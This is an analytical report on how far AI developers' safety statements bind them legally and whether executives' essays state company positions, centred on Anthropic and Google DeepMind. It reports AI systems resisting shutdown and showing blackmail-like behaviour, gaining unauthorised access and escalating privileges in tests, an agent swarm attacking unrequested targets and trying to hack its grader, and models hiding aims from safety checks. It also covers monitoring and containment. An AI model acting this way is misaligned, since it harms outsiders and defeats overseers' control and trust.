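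The Court left investors two main ways to challenge a statement of opinion. The statement can be false if the speaker does not hold the opinion. It can also mislead by omission, because investors assume that a company has some reasonable basis for its opinion. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. An AI developer would do the equivalent if it wrote "We believe the risk of losing control of our models is very low" without having tested for that risk, or after its own safety team had advised the opposite. One employee's dissent would not be enough to make the statement misleading, since Kagan also wrote that investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion.

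#### Who makes a statement

In *Janus* (2011), investors sued an investment adviser over prospectuses it had helped write for a group of mutual funds. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the funds had made the statements. Under Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter and added that naming someone as the source of a statement is strong evidence that they alone made it.

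The company is therefore the maker of a risk factor, not the lawyers who draft it. The maker of an essay on a chief executive's personal site is normally the chief executive, although courts often hold a company responsible for what its officers tell investors in the course of their work. It is harder to identify the maker of a research blog post. If managers can rewrite or block the post, the company arguably has ultimate authority over it, and internal review would then count for more in court than in the philosophers' tests.

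A company can also be liable for spreading statements it did not make. In *Lorenzo* (2019), the Court held that a banker who emailed investors statements written by his boss, knowing they were false, had taken part in a fraudulent scheme. A developer that promoted an executive's essay to investors, knowing it contained a falsehood, could not avoid liability just because the executive wrote it.

#### Personal accounts

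In July 2012 Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in a month. Netflix did not report this in a press release or filing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated because Regulation FD forbids listed companies to give important information to some investors before others. The SEC took no action, but in a 2013 report it explained how the rule applies to social media. A company may use an executive's account if it has told investors in advance to look there. Without that notice, a post on a personal account is unlikely to count as public disclosure, however many followers the account has.

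A company that tells investors it may use an executive's account for company news can face legal action over what the executive posts there. Tesla gave investors this notice about Elon Musk's Twitter account in 2013. After Musk posted in 2018 that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private, the SEC brought cases against him and Tesla, and each paid $20 million to settle. A jury in a separate suit by investors later found neither liable.

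Regulation FD has applied to Anthropic since its shares were listed, so investors can now check its filings to see whether Amodei's site is a recognised channel. A decision announced there would be properly disclosed to the market only if it is. A false post can be fraud even on an unrecognised account.

#### Vague aspirations

Courts dismiss many lawsuits over corporate promises because no reasonable investor would rely on such promises. In 2017 the federal appeals court for California rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after an investigation into his conduct. Shareholders argued that the company's code of ethics had misled them. The judges held that such a code is aspirational and does not guarantee that everyone follows it.

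The cover of Anthropic's registration statement refers to "our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", a phrase so general that an investor would find it very hard to prove false. Specific claims are riskier. In a consumer case over how much use of Claude the top subscription tiers offered, a federal magistrate judge in California found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let part of the suit go ahead, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. By the same reasoning, "we test every model for sabotage before staff use it" exposes a company to much more liability than "we take loss of control seriously", which gives companies a reason to keep their safety promises vague.

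### Leaders' warnings as evidence against their companies

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order against further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 13 November.

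In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders at length. They write that "Defendants tell us" the technology poses catastrophic risks and that the defendants assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation. The defendants are companies, but most of the quotations come from individuals. Sam Altman's two warnings about the end of humanity date from 2015, and at least one, a February blog post, appeared months before OpenAI existed. Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is recent, but it covers more than misalignment.

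Two of the texts can more plausibly be read as a company's own position. One is a passage in Anthropic's amended S-1 about whether insurers could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The other is a long 2025 paper by Google DeepMind's safety team, which the plaintiffs attribute to Google DeepMind itself and cite through a news article. The quotation most directly about loss of control is Mark Zuckerberg's, on "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence".

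Whether this mixture matters depends on what the plaintiffs use it to prove. If they offer a leader's words as the company's admission that its product is dangerous, California's evidence rules require that the company had authorised that person to speak for it on the subject, which is close to Lackey's condition. Altman's 2015 remarks would fail as admissions by OpenAI. But the plaintiffs also allege that the defendants "know" they have no reliable way to control their systems. The remarks could help show that Altman, who now runs OpenAI, has long been aware of the danger, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether he was speaking for a company.

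An antitrust suit from September treats a personal essay as company conduct. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers to the companies' chatbots allege this exchange was an illegal agreement among competitors. They also cite the employees' letter of July as an early sign of coordination. Their theory depends on the leaders having been able to commit their companies through public posts, and Hassabis had by then given up daily control of Google DeepMind. The companies have an obvious reason to reply that these were personal opinions, but doing so would weaken any later claim that the essays showed corporate leadership on safety.

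Plaintiffs also use far more ordinary texts. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which also names Altman as a defendant, opens by contradicting the company and cites its web page for parents. In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A company spokesperson told reporters in response that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards. This commitment was more specific than those on many strategy pages.

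### One sentence in four texts

If a developer publishes the sentence "Our systems could escape human control," that alone is unlikely to make anyone liable, because the sentence is a warning and very probably true. Most of the legal risk comes from what the developer leaves out.

In a safety framework, the sentence is a statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53 if the escape it describes could cause harm on the scale the act requires. The developer's main legal exposure comes from the sentences that follow. If the framework continues "so we will not use a model internally until it has passed our control tests", and the company skips the tests, it has failed to comply with its own framework and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. Investors in a listed company might also sue if they could show that the promise was specific, that the company knew it was false and that they lost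 money as a result.

Buyers who sue over a registration statement under section 11 do not have to prove intent. In rulings on Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, the federal appeals court for California allowed investors to sue over risk factors that described a problem as something that could happen when the company allegedly knew that it already had. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data after learning that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal and then dismissed it without a decision. An AI developer whose model had already broken out of a test environment and attacked outsiders would risk the same kind of suit if it described escape only as a possibility.

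When the chief executive publishes the sentence in a personal essay, section 11 does not apply, because the essay is not part of the registration statement. Rule 10b-5 applies if the essay misleads investors, but they must prove the author knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. If the author writes "I think", the rules on opinion also apply. The law is unsettled on whether the sentence also counts as the developer's own statement under SB 53. The argument that it does would be strongest for a sentence about the company's models or tests, and weakest for a forecast about AI in general.

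The same fraud rule covers what is said on a podcast, though listeners will find it harder to show that anyone reasonably relied on an offhand answer. A listed company has some protection for predictions, including spoken ones, but the speaker normally has to say that the statement is a prediction, warn that actual results may differ and refer listeners to a written document with the details. Executives read out these notices on investor calls but podcast guests seldom do, so a casual prediction can have less protection than a scripted one. The sentence is much harder to attribute to the company if a researcher says it instead of the chief executive.

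### Legal weight and sincerity

A registration statement carries more liability than any of the other texts, but it is not necessarily the company's most candid one. SEC rules require companies to describe the main factors that make their shares risky. Disclosing a risk also gives the company a defence, because if the harm occurs, it can reply that it warned investors. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include remote dangers along with likely ones, and no reason to rank them by how much they worry the directors.

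Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second kind of prospectus for the public. He identifies a real limit of risk factors, which cover dangers that could reduce the value of the shares. The death of a member of the public therefore appears there mainly as a potential lawsuit or loss of reputation.

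Readers of Anthropic's S-1 have drawn opposite conclusions about its tone. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the thezvi blog, thought Anthropic had downplayed the danger "quite a lot", with only brief mentions of existential risk. Both reactions make sense if the drafters wanted to mention every serious danger, for protection, while still making Anthropic sound like a normal company that people would invest in. Neither aim required them to state how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

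The law comes closer to testing a company's sincerity when the company offers reassurance than when it gives a warning. Few people sue over excessive caution, so a developer risks little by warning of an escape that it privately considers impossible. But if it writes "we believe this is very unlikely" without believing it, the statement of opinion is false under *Omnicare*, and internal emails or test results could prove it. A specific reassurance in a document that investors can sue over is therefore better evidence of what a company's leaders think than a warning in the same document, even though the warning is more likely to make the news.

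## Do Dario Amodei's essays state Anthropic's position?

Anthropic's warnings and reassurances about misalignment appear in at least eight texts. The company issued five of them: *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the August 2026 risk report and the S-1. Dario Amodei alone signed the other three. They are *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026; *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow down published that September (Amodei, 2026); and its November sequel.

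An essay could state the company's position on one subject and only its author's opinion on another. The table therefore separates what the texts say about how likely misalignment is by default, how bad it could be, and what the company will do.

| Text | How likely by default? | How bad could it be? | What will the company do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Core Views*, March 2023 | "no one knows how to train very powerful AI systems" to be reliably harmless | "catastrophic" | Prepare for easy and hard cases; "sound the alarm" if alignment proves unsolvable |
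| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening" | "existential danger" | Voluntary safety work and support for limited regulation |
| Constitution, January 2026 | Training is imperfect, so Claude may have flawed values | A takeover by AI systems is among the worst outcomes | Keep building AI, as a "calculated bet" |
| Scaling policy 3.4, July 2026 | Sets a threshold instead of an estimate | Sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely | Publish risk reports and "public goals"; no general duty to pause |
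| Risk report, August 2026 | "very unlikely" that a current model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Assesses catastrophic harm from current models | Mostly assertions, few promises |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Misbehaviour has occurred "across the industry" | Agents could take over "the entire internet" | "unilaterally committing" to outside evaluators inside the company |
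| Anthropic, S-1, October 2026 | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | "invest in safety and alignment" |
| Amodei, November 2026 | "very small" risks "with the right choices" | "serious risks" | Delay the next model; "we would stop" if safe AI looked impossible |

### How likely and how bad

*Core Views*, which Anthropic published in 2023, describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be. In the optimistic one, known training methods are more or less enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people. The company did not know which scenario was true, and it planned research that would be useful in all of them.

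Amodei took a narrower view in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the danger was real because some of the strange behaviours that training produces could be both persistent and destructive, but he concluded that misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He rejected the idea that trained systems will simply do as they are told, since developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating. He also rejected the argument that a model trained on many tasks learns that power helps with nearly all of them and so comes to seek power everywhere, which would make misalignment close to inevitable. He replied that this assumes a model with a single coherent goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from.

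This conclusion is compatible with *Core Views* (2023), but readers could not have predicted it from that text, and it gives the pessimistic scenario less weight than Anthropic had given it. In the constitution, published the same month as the essay, Anthropic explained that it wants Claude to accept human correction because training is imperfect and a model could end up with bad values without knowing it. That is a reason for precaution whether the chance of bad values is 2% or 60%.

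In November Amodei wrote that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small." Nolan reported that Amodei put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The two statements are consistent if Amodei doubts that everyone will make the right choices, because only the November sentence assumes them. A reader who saw only that sentence would think him less worried than one who saw only the percentage.

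The August risk report is more firmly reassuring than any of the essays, but it is about the models Anthropic had at the time. Even if those models pose little risk, their successors could pose a high risk. Nolan reported that Anthropic also warned investors in its S-1 that its models increasingly find ways around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their aims, and that its measurements of alignment may therefore get worse. This affects how far the report's reassurance can be trusted. Both documents are official, so someone who quotes only official documents can still give a one-sided account of Anthropic's view.

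The texts differ less on severity. All of them allow for a catastrophe, and the differences are mostly in how directly they describe one. *The Adolescence of Technology* is more vivid than any company document in the table. It includes scenarios in which AI systems exterminate humanity, for instance because they have concluded that they are in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else.

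### The gap in the scaling policy

The biggest change in what Anthropic says it will do came in February 2026, when it removed the general commitment to pause from its scaling policy. After that, the policy was no longer a good guide to whether Anthropic would slow down if its rivals did not.

Amodei's essays partly filled this gap. In September he announced that outside evaluators would get continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. In November he announced a delay in training the next model. Each announcement is more specific than the policy is about something Anthropic would do unilaterally, though neither amounts to a general duty to pause.

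### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). He thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. According to The State of AI, a news site, Hubinger estimated the danger at more than 10% within the decade. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

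This reply is easy to read as a corporate statement because Hubinger also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". "We" might mean Anthropic, its alignment researchers, or everyone who worries about the subject, but he said explicitly that the estimate was his own. There is a stronger case for treating his sentence about having no plan as the company's position, because it concerns alignment research, which he is in charge of. That sentence was also less of a departure than it appeared in news coverage, since Anthropic had written much the same about the whole field three years earlier in *Core Views*.

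Hubinger did not contradict the August risk report either. He judged the risk from current models to be low, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). His estimate was about what could happen over ten years.

Amodei published his call to slow down three days after Hubinger's reply. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Second, in an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the internet with a botnet,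 a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call the same day.

Altman and Musk's backing is some evidence that the essay was more than Amodei's private opinion. They run companies that compete with Anthropic, so they would have reason to agree to a proposal that developers limit their own speed only if Amodei could commit Anthropic to it. But their endorsements don't show that they agree with the essay's forecast, because a leader who thought the botnet scenario far-fetched might still want a slower race.

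### The registration statement

Hubinger's reply raised the question of whether Anthropic would also warn of existential risk in the prospectus for its coming share sale. The State of AI pointed out that existential risk had been easy for Anthropic to discuss for years, because it helped distinguish the company from competitors, and that officers and directors would soon have to sign a document about it. On 29 September, the Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) described the planned warning. The prospectus still contained the phrase "existential risks to humanity" when it became public on 26 October.

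Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. In SpaceX's filing, they took up 38 of more than 250. The best-known passage in Anthropic's filing discusses concerns that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the passage, the risk is greatest if such systems are misused, replicated, weaponised or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy.

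This statement is more limited than most headlines suggested. Anthropic reports a concern about advanced AI systems in general and acknowledges that some of its own people share it. Yet in a subheading, ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic says "its products" could pose the risk. Anthropic's sentence is also only partly about misalignment. Misuse and weaponisation are things people do, and either a thief or the system itself could carry out replication. Only the reference to autonomy points clearly to misalignment.

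The passages on Anthropic's use of its own models are more informative than the sentence about humanity, because they describe a mechanism and name Anthropic's own systems. The company tells investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. It warns that misaligned behaviour in this work could spoil the research, introduce weaknesses into the company's systems or later models, or leave models running "outside of our intended controls", as Nolan quotes it. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, highlights a related warning that a flaw in current models could spread to the next versions and compound in ways that are hard to detect.

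According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

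In September, though, the company had judged the models' behaviour in these incidents misaligned, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had carried on recklessly. The two statements are consistent, because a model can do something its developer never intended while working on the task it was given. But an investor who knew only the sentence about assigned tasks could easily think Anthropic had found no misalignment.

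#### Extreme or evasive?

Mills and Nolan both treated the filing as extraordinary, which it is for a prospectus. Mowshowitz found it timid compared with what Anthropic and its staff say elsewhere. He complained that it mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem.

He is right about the famous sentence, because "There are concerns" is a weaker claim than "we are concerned", and much weaker than what Hubinger had written in September. His criticism fits the passages on internal use less well, because a company that wanted to play down misalignment would be unlikely to volunteer that its models now do its safety research. Still, even those passages tend to describe the eventual harm as a loss to the business. The one Carpenter quotes concludes that Anthropic's ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely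 affected".

The filing and the essays differ most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. In September Amodei wrote that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making it the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Careful pursuit would be consistent with both texts. "If at all" is harder to reconcile with the filing, because it leaves open the choice not to pursue self-improvement, which by the company's own account to investors would mean losing to its rivals.

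Nolan's report also lists Amodei's reputation among the risk factors. That suggests Anthropic expects customers and officials to hold its chief executive's conduct and opinions against the company, no matter which website the opinions appear on.

### Why many readers treat the essays as the company's

The best evidence that Amodei's essays state Anthropic's position is that he used the November essay to announce a company decision, which he could do only as chief executive. He introduces the decision, to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation of models, with the words "We recently decided" (paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic therefore put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei added that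 no incident had prompted the delay.

Journalists reported the training delay in Amodei's essay as Anthropic's decision. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, made the company the subject of her headline and first sentence, and said its chief executive had announced the delay in the essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, treated the delay as a disclosure and the proposals for regulation as the author's. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

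The company has also acted on what Amodei wrote. In the September essay, he promised in bold type that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators. In November he reported that they had started work and linked to an update on the company's site. People who want to know what Anthropic will do next therefore have good reason to study the essays closely. On LessWrong, the commenter RogerDearnaley looked through the November essay for costly actions and pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

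Eleven days before the essay appeared, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model. The essay and the prospectus probably describe the same delay. If so, the essay accurately described a decision that the company had already disclosed in a document with far greater legal liability, which is some reason to trust the essays on such matters.

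But the texts give different reasons for the delay. In the prospectus, as EconoTimes reported it, Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards against theft of the model's weights. In the essay, Amodei cites both the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. These accounts are compatible, since a company can have two reasons and mention only one to investors. But the difference matters for anyone studying misalignment, because the delay counts as evidence of concern about misalignment only because of what Amodei wrote on his own website.

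### Why the essays may be only his

The essays are on a site that bears Amodei's name, and both essays on pacing open with his career and the illnesses that have affected him and his family. He writes his forecasts in the first person singular. He calls the botnet scenario "my worry", qualifies his judgement about how bad a more capable swarm could be with "in my opinion", and begins the November outline for legislation with "I suggest". He switches to "we" or "Anthropic" when he describes what the company has done, regularly enough that the switch looks deliberate.

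There is no public record of Anthropic's board approving any of the essays, whereas it has to approve the scaling policy. That approval may be more than a formality, because Amodei's control over the board appears limited. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders have a majority in most stockholder votes, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a special group of directors who make up a majority of the board. The directors also have to balance profit against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and they might disagree with Amodei about what that requires.

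Mowshowitz doubts that the trust limits the founders much. He expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely, and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, Amodei's essays predict very well what the board will do. They can still differ from the board's view, though, and readers couldn't tell from the essays alone.

Amodei's role also influences what he can write. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Amodei "has to take this position" that good choices can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to improve it. If Amodei makes this claim because the company's strategy requires it, the claim would be better evidence of Anthropic's official view and worse evidence of what he thinks.

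The filing can also become outdated. Mowshowitz concluded from the October draft that Anthropic would accept evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. A month later, Amodei announced a six-week delay that did not require rivals to do the same. The concession was modest, and he still opposed a general pause, but Mowshowitz's conclusion no longer described Anthropic's position.

If Anthropic's securities filings named Amodei's site as a channel for company news, the case for attributing its announcements to the company would be stronger. This would do little to show that his forecasts are also the company's, since investors can use the site for company news without treating everything on it as corporate opinion.

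### Assertions

The essays state Anthropic's position where Amodei reports what the company has done, decided or found. It is fair to attribute to Anthropic the claims that it delayed pretraining, that no incident caused the delay, and that evaluators are working inside the company. Only someone speaking for Anthropic could vouch for these claims, and some of them match texts the company published itself.

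The case for treating Amodei's proposals as Anthropic's position is weaker but still reasonable. In September he wrote of "our pacing framework", and Anthropic had already supported the employees' petition on the same subject in July. A writer could say that Anthropic favours slowing frontier AI development through coordination. Attributing every clause of the November outline to the company would go too far, because Amodei presents it as his own suggestion.

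Amodei's forecasts are his own, so it is wrong to write that Anthropic says there is a 25% chance of catastrophe or that the risks are very small. In its own name, the company has said that it considers severe, hidden misalignment very unlikely in its current models. It has also acknowledged that training does not reliably produce good values and that its measurements may get worse. In these texts, it has not put a number on the risk from future systems.

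### Commitments

An announcement counts as Anthropic's position without further evidence if the company has already carried it out. The delay to January is the clearest example. The embedded evaluators are another, though Anthropic could still remove them.

Promises about the future are much weaker when they appear only in an essay. Amodei's most far-reaching promise, made in brackets, is that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He does not specify what evidence would change the company's mind, who would decide, or whether Anthropic would stop training, deployment or both. Under the corresponding sentence in the scaling policy, Anthropic remains free to pause when it sees fit. In the essay, Amodei adds that the company would use that freedom, but under a condition nobody outside it can check.

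Amodei seems to recognise the difference, since he calls the November measures first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". One of them, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, is an experiment. Until the board writes such measures into the scaling policy or another document that Anthropic has to follow, they are good evidence of what the company currently intends, but Anthropic can drop them without amending anything. A comparison of developers' commitments should therefore record them separately from the policy, with the date.

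### Beliefs

The essays are the best available evidence of what Amodei himself believes, provided readers do not infer too much from what he leaves out. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) infers that Amodei thinks the risks can become very small without international coordination, because he mentions it so rarely in November. Lifland admits that Amodei never says this, and the inference looks doubtful because global coordination is the third step of the plan in the September essay. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary. He may still be right that Amodei expects alignment to be easier than this implies, since Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

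The essays are much weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leadership as a whole believes. Amodei is the most influential person at the company, but six other founders share control of the founders' votes, and the trust elects most of the board. The closest thing to a collective statement is the S-1's vague acknowledgement that there is concern within the organisation.

Amodei's published estimate of 10% to 25% and Hubinger's of more than 10% can't be combined into a single view inside Anthropic, because they don't cover the same period. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, while Amodei's, as reported, has no deadline. If Amodei expects much of the danger to come after that decade, the two men disagree about the next ten years.

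## How much do Shane Legg's remarks tell us about Google DeepMind's position?

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind and is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, but he does not run it, so he can't announce a delay or a new policy the way Dario Amodei can at Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind, under Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Legg has a long public record on the dangers of AI, including a rough estimate of the chance of human extinction, which Google DeepMind's main safety documents do not give.

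### A probability from 2011

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began asking researchers and others about the risks of AI, according to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. DeepMind was then about a year old and did not yet belong to Google. Kruel asked Legg for the probability of human extinction from "badly done AI". Legg replied that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part. But for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he gave a probability of "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

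Legg gave a range of 5% to 50% for the chance that AI kills everyone if developers build it badly. Kruel didn't ask how likely they were to do that, so it would be a mistake to report the range as the overall risk. If the chance of badly built AI were one in five, and well-made AI posed no danger, the overall risk would be between 1% and 10%. The range also covers only the first year or so after human-level AI, so it excludes a disaster that took a decade to unfold.

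His other answers show that he took the danger seriously. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought prolonged human suffering unlikely because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. But when Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build it, Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody can make a system safe without some idea of how it will work. He could therefore favour going ahead even though he ranked AI as the top risk.

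In 2011, as the founder of a small start-up, Legg was free to guess publicly at the odds of extinction. Around the time Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a LessWrong user wanted to ask him whether his opinion had changed. Legg replied that they were not doing any media and that he couldn't comment. The 2011 answers are good evidence of what Legg believed then, but they can't be a statement of Google DeepMind's position, because Google formed Google DeepMind only in 2023.

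### A personal opinion in 2023

In a 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg what it would take to align human-level and superhuman AI. Legg asked whether Patel meant what DeepMind was currently doing or what Legg thought needed doing, and Patel chose the second. Legg still gave a short list of the company's work, which included interpretability (research into what happens inside a model) and testing models for dangerous capabilities. He could vouch for that list as an officer of the company, but the rest of his answer was his own opinion.

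Legg thought that trying to contain a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", and that developers therefore have to give it good values from the start. He compared the system to a person facing a hard ethical decision, who should not act on the first thing that comes to mind. The system would list its options, use a model of the world to predict the results of each, judge those results by ethical principles and choose the best option. People would check its reasoning along the way.

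Patel objected that this misses the usual worry, which is that a powerful system may predict the effects of its actions well but care about different effects than people do. Legg answered that the system also needs a deep understanding of human ethics, that society has to choose the principles, and that developers then have to specify them. When Patel asked how a system would come to hold the right values, Legg conceded, "Yeah, that's the challenge." He was more confident that good enough principles exist, saying he was "pretty sure" that people could come up with a set of ethics much better than what "the so-called doomers" fear from AGI.

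Patel also asked whether rewarding a system whenever it seems to follow the principles might train it to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement has "some dangerous aspects" and thought it more robust to examine the system's reasoning and question it at length about ethics. He thus admitted that training could produce deception, but didn't indicate how often he expected it to. Patel never asked him for a probability of extinction, so the lack of one in the 2023 interview doesn't suggest that he had become less worried.

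The clearest evidence about attribution came when Patel asked whether Google DeepMind had a framework for such checks. Legg replied that this was "not so much a Google DeepMind perspective" and that there were many different views within the company. He made this distinction unprompted, and few people who speak for a developer separate their own views from the company's so plainly.

A reader on LessWrong nevertheless attributed the answer to the industry. *Shane Legg interview on alignment* recommends the ten minutes on this subject and calls the interview "a significant update on the alignment thinking of current leading AGI labs". The reader also placed "deliberative dialogues" at the centre of Legg's proposal. Legg mentioned Deliberative Dialogue only later in the conversation, as a project that Geoffrey Irving led at DeepMind and one of several approaches he found promising. The reader's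 summary therefore presented Legg's opinion and one team's project as a company's plan. The reader reasonably argued that Legg was likely to influence alignment work at Google, but that was a prediction about the company's later position, and it turned out to be only partly right.

### Speaking for a paper

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published the 145-page paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Its roughly 30 authors include Legg, Rohin Shah, Four Flynn and Anca Dragan. These four also signed the company's post about it, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), and Legg helped present the paper to the press. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) quotes him as saying that the paper was neither a recipe for safety nor a counsel of despair, and that AGI "can and should be regulated".

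Legg had a much better claim to speak for the company here than in 2023. He was presenting a paper the company had chosen to publish, on a subject that is in his job title, and he attached no disclaimer to the remarks Axios quoted. But his call for regulation was vague enough to be compatible with almost any law.

The paper also differs from what Legg told Patel. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train and supervise a model so that it is aligned. The second is to monitor the model and restrict what it can reach, to limit the damage if the first fails. This second line is a form of containment, which Legg had dismissed two years earlier as a way to deal with very capable systems. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought containment would work only for the weaker systems that come first. Either way, anyone who relied on the interview to learn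 Google DeepMind's approach would have missed the second line of defence.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" sorts the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and addresses only the first two in detail. Its definition of misalignment is narrower than the usual one, because the system has to know that it is acting against its developer's intentions. The assistant that invented a move to Portugal was misaligned in this sense only if it knew that its developer would object. Otherwise it made a mistake. Structural risks are harms that arise when many people and systems interact, although none of them is clearly at fault. Because mistakes and structural risks are outside the paper's main scope, it can't show how worried its authors are about AI going wrong in general.

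### The framework and the model report

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is better evidence than Legg's remarks of what the company says it will do. In the first version, from May 2024, the company set thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks, but wrote little about models that deceive their developers. In February 2025 it added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while working against them. It set thresholds for a model's ability to understand its own situation and to get around oversight. It suggested monitoring the model's written reasoning automatically, but admitted that this could stop being enough as models improved. In the third version, from September 2025, it also addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down.

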